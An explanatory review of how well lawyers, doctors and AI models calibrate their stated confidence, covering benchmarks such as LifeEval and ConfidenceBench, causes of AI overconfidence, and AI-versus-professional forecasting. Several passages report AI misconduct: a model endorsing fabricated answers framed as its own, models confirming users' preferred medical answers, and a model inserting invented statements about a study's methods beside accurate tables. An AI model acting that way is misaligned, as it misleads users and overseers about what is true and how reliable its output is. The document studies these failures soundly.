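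Rude (2023) applies this distinction to experts and predicts that a single figure will seem more credible when the answer is knowable, and that a range will seem more credible when the answer depends on chance. A patient might accept that four in ten people with her cancer live another year, because no doctor could say which four. But if her doctor said that a lump had a 40% chance of being cancer, she would want to know why he had not ordered a biopsy.

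*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports five experiments in which participants paid limited attention to whether an advisor's wording fitted the kind of uncertainty involved. They may react to "I am not sure" mainly because it sounds hesitant. Woo also found that people often became less sure of their own answer when an advisor agreed with it but sounded uncertain, even though the evidence was clear. This happened most consistently when the advisor was an expert and the participant was much more confident than the advisor, so a hesitant expert may help to correct an overconfident client.

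Advisors who learn from these studies to hide doubts about themselves would harm their clients. A lawyer who rarely handles patents may be unsure of a point that a specialist could settle in an hour, and the client needs to know that to hire the specialist. A doctor can express the same kind of doubt as a number and say what would resolve it, for example by telling a patient that she is 70% sure he has pneumonia and that an X-ray should confirm or rule it out. None of the sports studies tested advice like that.

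### When the client has more at stake

Participants in the 2023 studies could win at most a few dollars, and they knew that sports results are uncertain. A client who believes she is in the right may think her lawsuit has a correct answer that a good lawyer should know. Gaertig and Simmons warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions, and may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation to the forecast. A doctor can do this honestly, for example by firmly recommending an operation that has a 70% chance of working.

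Clients also hope for a particular answer, whereas someone predicting the points in a football game usually doesn't care about the total. Stavrova and Evans point out that research on advice had not considered how people react when a confident advisor predicts something they don't want. Because people are generally readier to believe what suits them, a client may forgive an advisor's uncertainty when it leaves room for hope but resent it when it casts doubt on a result she was counting on.

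### What patients want to know

People with advanced cancer provide a harder test, because for them the forecast is about their own death. Researchers interviewed 590 such patients at American clinics and followed them until they died or the study ended. Of these patients, 71% wanted their doctor to tell them how long they had left if the doctor knew, but only 17.6% remembered a doctor giving an estimate. Only half were willing to guess their own survival. Those who remembered an estimate made much more realistic guesses:

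| | Remembered a doctor's estimate | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Median guess of own survival | 12 months | 48 months |
| Median actual survival | 4.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Guess was over five years too long | 10% | 35% |

Even the better-informed patients were too hopeful. The median estimate they remembered hearing was six months, half as long as their own median guess.

Patients who expected to live longer were less likely to have asked doctors not to resuscitate them, and more likely to prefer life-prolonging treatment over comfort care.

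The patients who remembered an estimate were somewhat sadder than those who did not, but the difference was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for age, type of cancer, physical condition and other factors. They were no more anxious, and they were as likely to report a strong relationship with their doctor, including trust and respect.

Doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed ready to hear bad news, so the study can't prove that frankness is harmless. Adjusting for some differences between patients reduced the 36-month gap between their guesses to 17 months. The study also measured the effects of hearing an estimate at all, so it doesn't show how patients would respond to a doctor who explained how uncertain the estimate was.

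In *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, a survey of 524 Dutch patients, 25% to 31% preferred not to hear a general estimate of their life expectancy or their risk of dying within one, two or five years. They more often gave optimism, avoidance or trouble understanding the information as reasons. Doctors can respect both preferences by first asking patients whether they want an estimate.

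### Patients who don't know that they disagree

*Determinants of Patient-Oncologist Prognostic Discordance in Advanced Cancer* (Gramling, Fiscella and colleagues, 2016) asked 236 patients and their 38 oncologists how likely each patient was to live two more years. Both groups chose from seven answers between 0% and 100%. Only answers more than one step apart, such as 90% and 50%, counted as disagreement. By that test, 68% of patients disagreed with their oncologist, and nearly all of them were more optimistic than the oncologist.

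The researchers also asked the patients what they thought their oncologist would say. Of the 161 patients who disagreed with their oncologist, 144 did not know that they disagreed. Forty-two of them said they had no idea what their oncologist thought, and the other 102, or 43% of everyone in the study, wrongly believed they knew. Patients are entitled to be more hopeful than their doctors, but these patients could not weigh their doctor's view against their own because they had never taken it in. All but two of the 161 wanted to take part in decisions about their treatment.

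Doctors and patients may remember the same conversation differently. *First impressions* compared their accounts of 184 first visits to a cancer specialist and found 65 disagreements about prognosis. In 22 of these, the patient said nobody had discussed it and the doctor said they had. In 52% of the 65 disagreements, the oncologist remembered discussing the prognosis completely.

Training may not be enough to close the gap. Gramling and colleagues studied patients in a randomized trial of coaching patients to ask questions and teaching oncologists to communicate better. Disagreement was about as common with this help (69%) as without it (68%).

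Some patients may also resist what they hear. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, researchers interviewed 90 patients whose cancer had progressed or whose condition had worsened, right after an appointment. Most (88%) said they wanted information about their prognosis, and 35% said they had received it that day. Yet 73% put their chance of a cure above 50%, and 62% wanted the oncologist to find ways to keep them hopeful.

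### Words and numbers

An advisor can also speak frankly and still leave the client with the wrong probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the report, meant about a 65% chance. His colleagues had agreed to the phrase, but when he asked them what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

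A gap much smaller than that can change a client's decision. The plaintiff from the section on lawyers, for example, has a $60,000 offer for her $100,000 claim and should refuse it only if her chance of winning is above 70%. Her lawyer thinks the chance is 60% and tells her she is "likely" to win. If she takes this to mean 80%, she will go to trial and end up $10,000 worse off on average, even though the lawyer's estimate was perfectly calibrated.

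People also interpret probability words differently from their official definitions. European drug regulators call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, but people who read only the word usually guess a much higher figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, but readers usually guess a lower probability.

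In 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues tested the effect of printing a numerical range beside each probability phrase used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People who saw both the phrase and the range gave answers closer to the intended meaning, but many still answered outside the range.

An advisor can give a numerical range without losing trust. Gaertig and Simmons note that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found people trusted a scientific source no less when it put a numerical range around an estimate. When a source expressed uncertainty only in words, people had less trust in the estimate, though not in the source.

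Words like "likely" can also mislead a client who gets a second opinion. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found in 2022 that people who hear "60%" from two advisors tend to settle on about 60%, but people who hear "likely" from both tend to conclude that the event is very likely. Becoming more confident makes sense if each advisor knows something the other doesn't. But two doctors who have read the same scan are mostly relying on the same evidence, and a patient who hears "likely" from both may become more confident than either doctor.

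## How well do AI systems' stated probabilities match their accuracy?

Language models tend to be overconfident, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the questions. On one set of medical exam questions, GPT-5's average confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy. A later model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, solved 10% of the research problems in mathematics it was tested on, while its average estimate of its chance of solving them was 62%. Most tests of AI calibration use short questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about how well calibrated AI advice is.

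### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

Before a language model writes each word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every one that could come next. If a question offers options A to D and the model gives the letter B a probability of 80%, a researcher can treat 80% as its confidence in B. Chatbot users normally can't see these probabilities, and developers withhold some of them even from researchers. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026), and Michael and colleagues could not get them for GPT-o3.

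The probability a model assigns to a word also differs from the probability that its answer is true. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer is C, it assigns a high probability to the letter C as its final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Another method is to ask the same question several times. Models choose words partly at random, so their answers vary, and if seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%. Any user can do this, but asking a legal question ten times is tedious. The method fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked the small model Gemma 3 4B 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The model got 48% of them right every time and 36% wrong every time.

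The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. Most of the studies below use this method because it works with every model and gives the only one of the three numbers that a user can get from a single reply. A user who doesn't ask for a number has to judge the model's confidence from its wording.

Different ways of measuring a model's internal confidence can give different results for the same answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how assertively models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B worded their reasoning with measures of their internal confidence. The correlation was 0.63 for the measure based on word probabilities but only 0.10 for the one based on repeated answers.

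### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap is close to the lawyers' seven, but it hides large differences between models and between subjects. These are the results for three of the stronger models, with average confidence first and accuracy second:

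| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 92% / 84% | 83% / 86% | 99% / 85% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 83% / 99% | 76% / 98% | 93% / 99% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 71% / 45% | 82% / 97% | 98% / 97% |
| Judging a supplied answer | 96% / 52% | 54% / 52% | 60% / 52% |

For the last row, the researchers showed the model an answer, described it as the model's own earlier work and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of these answers were deliberate fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always endorsed them.

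Claude Sonnet 4 was 16 points underconfident on reading comprehension and 26 points overconfident on logic puzzles. Subtracting a fixed amount from its stated confidence would not correct both errors, so a user would need to know how it performs on the kind of question being asked.

### The life-expectancy test

Questions about different subjects differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. It works like this:

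1. The model learns a person's sex and minimum age, for example that an American man has lived at least 25 years.
2. It guesses the age at which he will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
3. The researchers use official US life tables to calculate the true probability that the guess is that close.
4. They compare the two probabilities.

The third step adds up the chance of dying at each age within range:

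True probability = Σ (chance of living to that age × chance of dying at that age)

Suppose the model guesses that a man will die at 78 and must be within one year, so it is right if he dies at 77, 78 or 79. If 3% of men who reach 25 die at each of those ages, the true probability that the guess is right is 9%. If the model only has to be within 20 years, the range is 58 to 98, when most men die, so it should be far more confident.

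The researchers don't have to wait for anyone to die, and they can compare each stated probability with a true probability instead of a single outcome. The results again show the hard-easy effect. On the hardest items, where the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34%, while the true figure was 10%. On the easiest, they stated 81%, while the true figure was 92%.

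Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed almost equally well, but they differed in how well they judged how likely their guesses were to be right. Claude Haiku 3, the worst at this, was 80% confident in guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. The chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, much as people do.

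Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. About 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of GPT-o3's showed clear signs of this, but almost none of Claude Sonnet 3.7's did, and its calibration error was still only 0.040. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no sign of memorization, average calibration error was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. The reasoning models' advantage therefore seems real, but they were also mostly newer and larger, and either difference could help explain it.

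### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions required precise arithmetic and another quarter required spatial reasoning. Others asked for particular words from famous books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of Harry Potter. The rest were practically unknowable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

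The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. In this selection of the results, the last column is the score each would have earned by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy):

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Score for a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
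| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.14 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.25 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score because Gemini got more questions right, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between their calibration errors is small enough to be chance, since Gemini's varied by about 0.02 from run to run. A clearer case of accuracy without calibration appears lower in the ranking, where Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.5% against 69.0%) but had a larger calibration error (0.141 against 0.096).

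Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated probabilities scored only as well as a constant 69% would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have with a constant probability. It was one of Google's newest models, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration. Within a generation, though, the larger model always had the better Brier score.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that differences in accuracy distort such comparisons, whether they use the Brier score or expected calibration error. The human figure is also very weak evidence, because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

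### Newer models

Two later studies tested models released since ConfidenceBench's. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models work like a junior financial analyst's. Each model had to answer 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented credit memos, minutes and company reports. In one version, the folder held only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, the answer lay among many irrelevant documents. Sánchez's figures for two of the models imply these averages:

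| | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 98% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents only | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 88% | 81% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%, so users could learn almost nothing from the number. Claude Fable 5 lowered its confidence when the search got harder, but not by enough. The true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller than measured, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Confident wrong answers were still common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

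The other study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then spent about three weeks working on them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly worded, 87 remained. Based on its stated probabilities, the model should have settled about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

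The model's Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by assigning 10% to every conjecture. Its probabilities were still useful for choosing which conjectures to work on. The model settled three of the eight conjectures that it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 that it rated below 60%. If we pick one settled and one unsettled conjecture at random, there is a 71% chance that the model gave the settled one a higher probability.

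Part of this overconfidence comes from selection. A model that picks the 100 most promising problems from a large set will pick many that it has overrated, as lawyers can when they choose their cases. The problems were also extremely hard, and nobody knows how the model would have rated the ones it left out. The result is a reason for caution about an AI system's estimate of its chances of succeeding at a long task, more than about its confidence in a finished answer.

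### Why are models overconfident?

Random error accounts for some overconfidence on hard questions in models, as it does in people. Researchers have proposed several further causes.

One possible cause of overconfidence in AI systems is training on human preferences. After a model has learned to predict text, developers show people pairs of its answers, ask which they prefer and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. If these people use the confidence heuristic, as Price and Stone's students did when they chose a financial advisor, they will reward answers that sound sure. Michael and colleagues suggest that this could teach models to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

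There is some evidence that training can make models overconfident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate example answers tend to be well calibrated, while training that maximizes a reward produces overconfidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested small models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 8B stated a confidence of about 50% before this training and 88% after it, but Mistral 7B stated about 60% both times. The comparison doesn't account for changes in accuracy.

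Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed another cause in 2025: the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores a quarter of a point more on average than abstaining. Developers who pick the version with the highest score will therefore pick one that guesses.

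A test could remove this incentive by deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs three points and p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average:

p − 3 × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is more than 75%, so a model less confident than that would do better to abstain. The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains less well why they overstate their confidence, since a model can guess and still state 25% confidence. The better models in ConfidenceBench did roughly that on the unknowable questions.

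A third explanation is that stated confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn from their training data how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. The models' preference for round numbers fits this account.

### The signal inside the model

A model's internal calculations can indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar tested this on small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. They then fitted a simple formula to predict this share from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, using only those produced before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions had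 a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

They fitted a second formula to predict the model's stated confidence. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the accuracy and stated confidence directions, it was below 0.04. So the activations can shift in the direction associated with a likely mistake without the stated confidence falling.

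With a slightly different method of finding the directions, the result rose to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, as most people would ask it to.

Miao and Ungar may go too far in concluding that the model has the knowledge but fails to report it. They found the signal by fitting a formula to questions whose answers they already had, which doesn't prove that the model could use the signal without such help. They also tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models are thought to have.

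### Attempts to align the two

Miao and Ungar went on to use the internal signal to correct the stated one. For each maths question, their system estimated the chance of a right answer from the activations. It then altered the activations while the model was stating its confidence, pushing the number up or down towards that estimate. Expected calibration error fell in all three models:

| Model | Before | After |
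|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the method needs access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also needs a set of similar questions with known answers, and it took the average of 50 confidence ratings for each question.

Cacioli instead tried retraining a model, Gemma 3 4B, which had stated near-total confidence in 98% of its trivia answers and got 57% right. In each training example, the stated confidence matched how often the model had answered that question correctly in ten attempts. The first version, which Cacioli had registered in advance, failed. It used only questions that the model usually got right, so almost none of the examples stated low confidence.

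A second version included the other questions and did better. The retrained model gave a probability of either 95% or 5%. It was right 77% of the time when it gave 95%, and 22% of the time when it gave 5%. It had learned to separate its good answers from its bad ones, but both probabilities were still about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points. Its accuracy on a different exam rose sharply, but Cacioli says others need to replicate that gain.

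A simple table could correct the remaining error by converting 95% to 77% and 5% to 22%. Such corrections adjust a model's output without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling, a common method, makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount fitted to questions with known answers. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as nine times in ten. Both methods depend on new questions resembling those used to fit the correction. For example, a correction fitted to Claude Sonnet 4's reading comprehension answers would have raised its confidence, making it even more overconfident on logic puzzles.

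Developers could also reward calibration during training. *Position* (2026) proposes scoring a model's prediction of its own accuracy with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which rewards honest estimates. This would directly change the incentive that preference training may distort.

Asking a model to be more careful seems to achieve little. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to medical questions, the strongest of which said there might be too little information to make a diagnosis with certainty. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 80%. Gani and colleagues tried instructions that had helped ordinary models match their wording to their internal confidence. In reasoning models, the instructions improved accuracy but barely changed how well wording matched internal confidence.

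### Why good exam results do not establish good advice

An exam question normally contains every fact needed to answer it, but someone asking for advice may leave out the most important one because she doesn't know it matters. A tenant who asks whether her landlord can evict her, for example, may not mention that her lease has expired. A good advisor would ask about the lease, or give a lower probability until he knew.

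Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and reported 81% confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.040. The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its confidence fell only to 69%. The older GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, but was wrong with more than 80% confidence on 43% of all the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

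The test left the right diagnosis off the list of answers but kept all of the patient's details. "Insufficient information" is therefore an odd answer for a model that worked out the diagnosis and found it missing from the list. The result shows that good calibration can disappear when the form of a question changes, but it does not measure how well GPT-5 notices that a patient has left something out.

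Advice also tends to be longer than the single answer a benchmark usually scores. A letter about a legal dispute might contain 20 separate claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With only one confidence figure for the whole letter, the client can't know which claims to check. Sánchez describes a case in which Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare Sánchez's paper, presented accurate tables of results alongside invented statements about how the study worked, with no obvious change in tone. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but no test that scores a single short answer would detect it.

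When an answer has no stated probability, its wording may also be a poor guide to its accuracy. Gani and colleagues had another AI system rate how decisive the models' reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 on legal questions, where it got 76% right, and 0.68 on a very difficult general exam, where it got 6% right. Cautious wording can be just as uninformative. When other researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on long examples of reasoning, its output expressed far more hesitation and self-doubt, but its internal confidence barely fell.

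Exam questions are also neutral, whereas people asking for advice often want a particular answer. In *Frontier Thinking*, the company Pareto describes asking GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions such as "Is my dizziness just a panic attack?" ten times each. Two of the three models opened by confirming the suggested answer instead of first acknowledging uncertainty. This evidence is weak because the test looked only at the opening sentences and didn't ask for probabilities. But a patient who already believes the cause is a panic attack may stop reading after "yes", and a model's calibration on medical exams would not reveal that risk.

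## Do AI systems forecast better than professionals on the same questions?

On public questions that resolve within a few months, a team of the best AI systems now forecasts about as well as a team of professional forecasters. The evidence is thinner in law, where a specially trained model correctly predicted a few more US Supreme Court decisions than a human crowd did in a single term. In medicine, an AI system has diagnosed hard cases more accurately than doctors, but that study compared diagnoses, not probabilities. None of these comparisons had an AI system and a professional advise the same client.

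### What a fair comparison needs

The AI system and the professionals must forecast the same questions for their records to be comparable. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record means little if every question is as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

For a fair comparison, AI systems and professionals also need to have the same information and forecast at the same time. A lawyer who has met the witnesses knows things that an AI system can't learn from the file, and someone who forecasts the day before a verdict has an advantage over someone who forecast months earlier.

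A fair comparison requires that the AI system had no access to the outcomes. Language models are trained on huge collections of text, so a model asked to "predict" a two-year-old ruling may reproduce it from its training data, and a model with internet access may look it up. Researchers can test a model on events from after its training or, better, on events that haven't happened yet. The National Law Review published forecasts by three legal AI products before the Supreme Court ruled on the case, so the products could not have had access to the ruling, but one case can't show whether anyone's probabilities are calibrated.

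A fair comparison also requires AI systems and professionals to state probabilities and be scored by the same rule. Most published comparisons only count right answers, which treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one and so can't reveal overconfidence.

The result also depends on which people the AI systems are compared with. The median of ten forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical forecaster in the group, because individual errors partly cancel. Comparing a group of AI systems with a single professional would therefore partly measure the benefit of combining forecasts.

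### One term of the Supreme Court

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Supreme Court cases from the terms that began in 2010 through 2023. The model then predicted 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. Using data from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the oral argument transcript, it estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse the lower court. Stiglitz then used these probabilities to simulate the justices' votes 10,000 times, and took the share of simulations in which a majority voted to reverse as the probability of reversal.

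The human competition came from FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. The last row shows what a forecaster would have scored by always predicting a reversal:

| | Individual votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 80% | 76% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The model could do worse than the crowd at predicting votes but better at predicting case outcomes because five votes are usually enough to decide a case. If all nine justices vote to reverse and a forecaster expects only six to do so, she gets three votes wrong but still predicts the outcome correctly.

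A lead of six percentage points over 56 cases is about three cases. Even if the model and the crowd disagreed on only those three, one side or the other would win all three a quarter of the time by chance. Stiglitz also breaks down 54 of the cases by how the justices split, and on those the model got only two more right than the crowd, 44 to 42. In the previous term, the crowd slightly outperformed general AI models that Amit Haim and colleagues had prompted to make predictions. Those models got between 76% and 82% of cases right.

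The model also relied heavily on the Court's tendency to reverse. It predicted reversal in 47 cases, while the Court reversed in 41, and it identified only 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court's decision. In the other 8, a party who had won in the lower court and relied on the model would have wrongly expected to lose.

The crowd had more information than the model because its members could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to predict once oral argument ended. There is also a small risk that information about the outcomes leaked into the model's inputs and improved its predictions. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the term began, and Stiglitz kept the whole term out of the training data. But other leading language models extracted the facts about each case, and any of them trained after the rulings could have included hints of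 the results. Stiglitz has been posting live predictions since September 2025, which avoids this problem.

### Is the Supreme Court model calibrated?

Stiglitz scored the crowd only on accuracy, so the study can't show whether the crowd or the model was better calibrated. It reports the model's calibration, unlike earlier attempts to predict the Court.

The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. This was better than forecasting the term's base rate of reversal every time, which would have scored 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 for votes and 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 for cases. Stiglitz instead compares the model's score for votes with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with certainty every time. That standard is easy to beat, so the comparison makes the model's advantage look much larger.

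Expected calibration error was 0.058 for votes, using ten bands of probability. Because there were so few cases, Stiglitz could use only three bands for the case forecasts, which gave an error of 0.09. With about 19 cases in each band, a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an error of 0.07 or 0.08 by chance. The result is therefore consistent with good calibration, but a model whose probabilities were off by several percentage points could easily have produced it too. The 501 votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would, because forecast errors tend to be correlated within a case.

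### Accuracy without understanding the case

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated this ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological line-up rather than analysis of the case.

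This can happen on a court with six conservatives and three liberals if a model predicts a six-to-three split along ideological lines in every case. When the Court rules unanimously for the side the conservatives favor, the model still gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right, even though it failed to predict that the justices would agree.

The four models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds. Another writer found the same tendency after giving a popular AI model the briefs from the 2024–25 term, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, which does not name the model. That model predicted that 21% of cases would be unanimous and 42% would split six to three, but 42% were actually unanimous.

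Stiglitz's specially trained model shows some of the same pattern. It got 86% of votes right in cases that split six to three, but 66% in those that split seven to two. It also correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings. A client whose case depends on a technical point of procedure should therefore expect such a model to be less accurate than it is overall.

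### Why this does not test a lawyer's advice

The FantasySCOTUS crowd is not a panel of lawyers. Its top player for the 2024 term told Reason (2025) that he was a foreigner with no formal legal training in the United States.

An older experiment did use legal experts. Theodore Ruger and colleagues asked 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers to predict cases in their own fields before oral argument, for the term that began in October 2002. According to Stiglitz, the experts got 59% of cases right, or 66% when the researchers took a vote among them on each case. A simple algorithm got 75% right from six facts, such as the subject of the case and the court it came from. The experts and the algorithm were about equal at predicting individual justices' votes. This comparison also measured only accuracy, and the experts were predicting other people's cases, so they had no clients to please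 and no side to take.

Forecasting a trial is a different task from forecasting a Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court has nine known judges with long public records, and it mostly chooses between two results on evidence that is already complete. A trial lawyer has to estimate whether a client will get at least a certain sum, which may depend on a witness who has not yet testified or on an opponent's willingness to settle. According to the National Law Review, there is often much less information about how lower-court judges think, but routine cases with clear precedents should be easier to predict than the unsettled ones that reach the Supreme Court. Trial forecasts could therefore be either better or worse than Supreme Court forecasts.

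Researchers could answer this question by extending Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study of 481 lawyers. Each lawyer would record a minimum goal and a probability of achieving it, as before. With the client's permission, an AI system would read the same file on the same day and give its own probability. Someone other than the lawyer would record the result. The AI system could beat the lawyers without being exceptionally accurate, since the most confident civil lawyers in the original study did worse than a constant forecast would have.

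### Diagnosing hard cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its AI system MAI-DxO with doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

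This test resembles medical advice more closely than an exam does, because the system had to decide what to ask. It is strong evidence about accuracy on these cases, though generalists would often refer a very hard case to a specialist. But counting correct diagnoses can't show who was better calibrated.

If MAI-DxO had stated 99% confidence in every diagnosis of a hard case, and the doctors had stated 36% in each of theirs, the system would have been overconfident by 16 points and the doctors perfectly calibrated. The system would still have had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.23, because it was right much more often. A patient should therefore prefer the system's diagnosis, but should not rely on its 99% figure when deciding whether to have a risky operation without a second test.

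Existing calibration results for AI systems and doctors don't show which would do better on the same questions, because the two groups were tested on different ones. For example, GPT-5 was well calibrated on Indian entrance exams, but that doesn't show whether it would have done better than the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study, who greatly overestimated the likelihood of four common conditions.

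Survival would be a good subject for a direct comparison because the outcome can be known for certain, often within weeks. The palliative care doctors' forecasts in Stone and colleagues' study already provide a benchmark. An AI system would have to forecast for the same patients from notes written on the same day. Even then, the doctors would have seen the patients, so if they forecast better, researchers would still need to find out whether they judged the evidence better or just had more of it.

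### Ten professionals against ten bots

The fairest comparisons come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. It has run a series of tournaments between bots and professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their records on the site. The bots are programs that search for news and ask one or more language models for a probability. Both sides give probabilities for events that have not happened yet.

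For each question, Metaculus compares the probability that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

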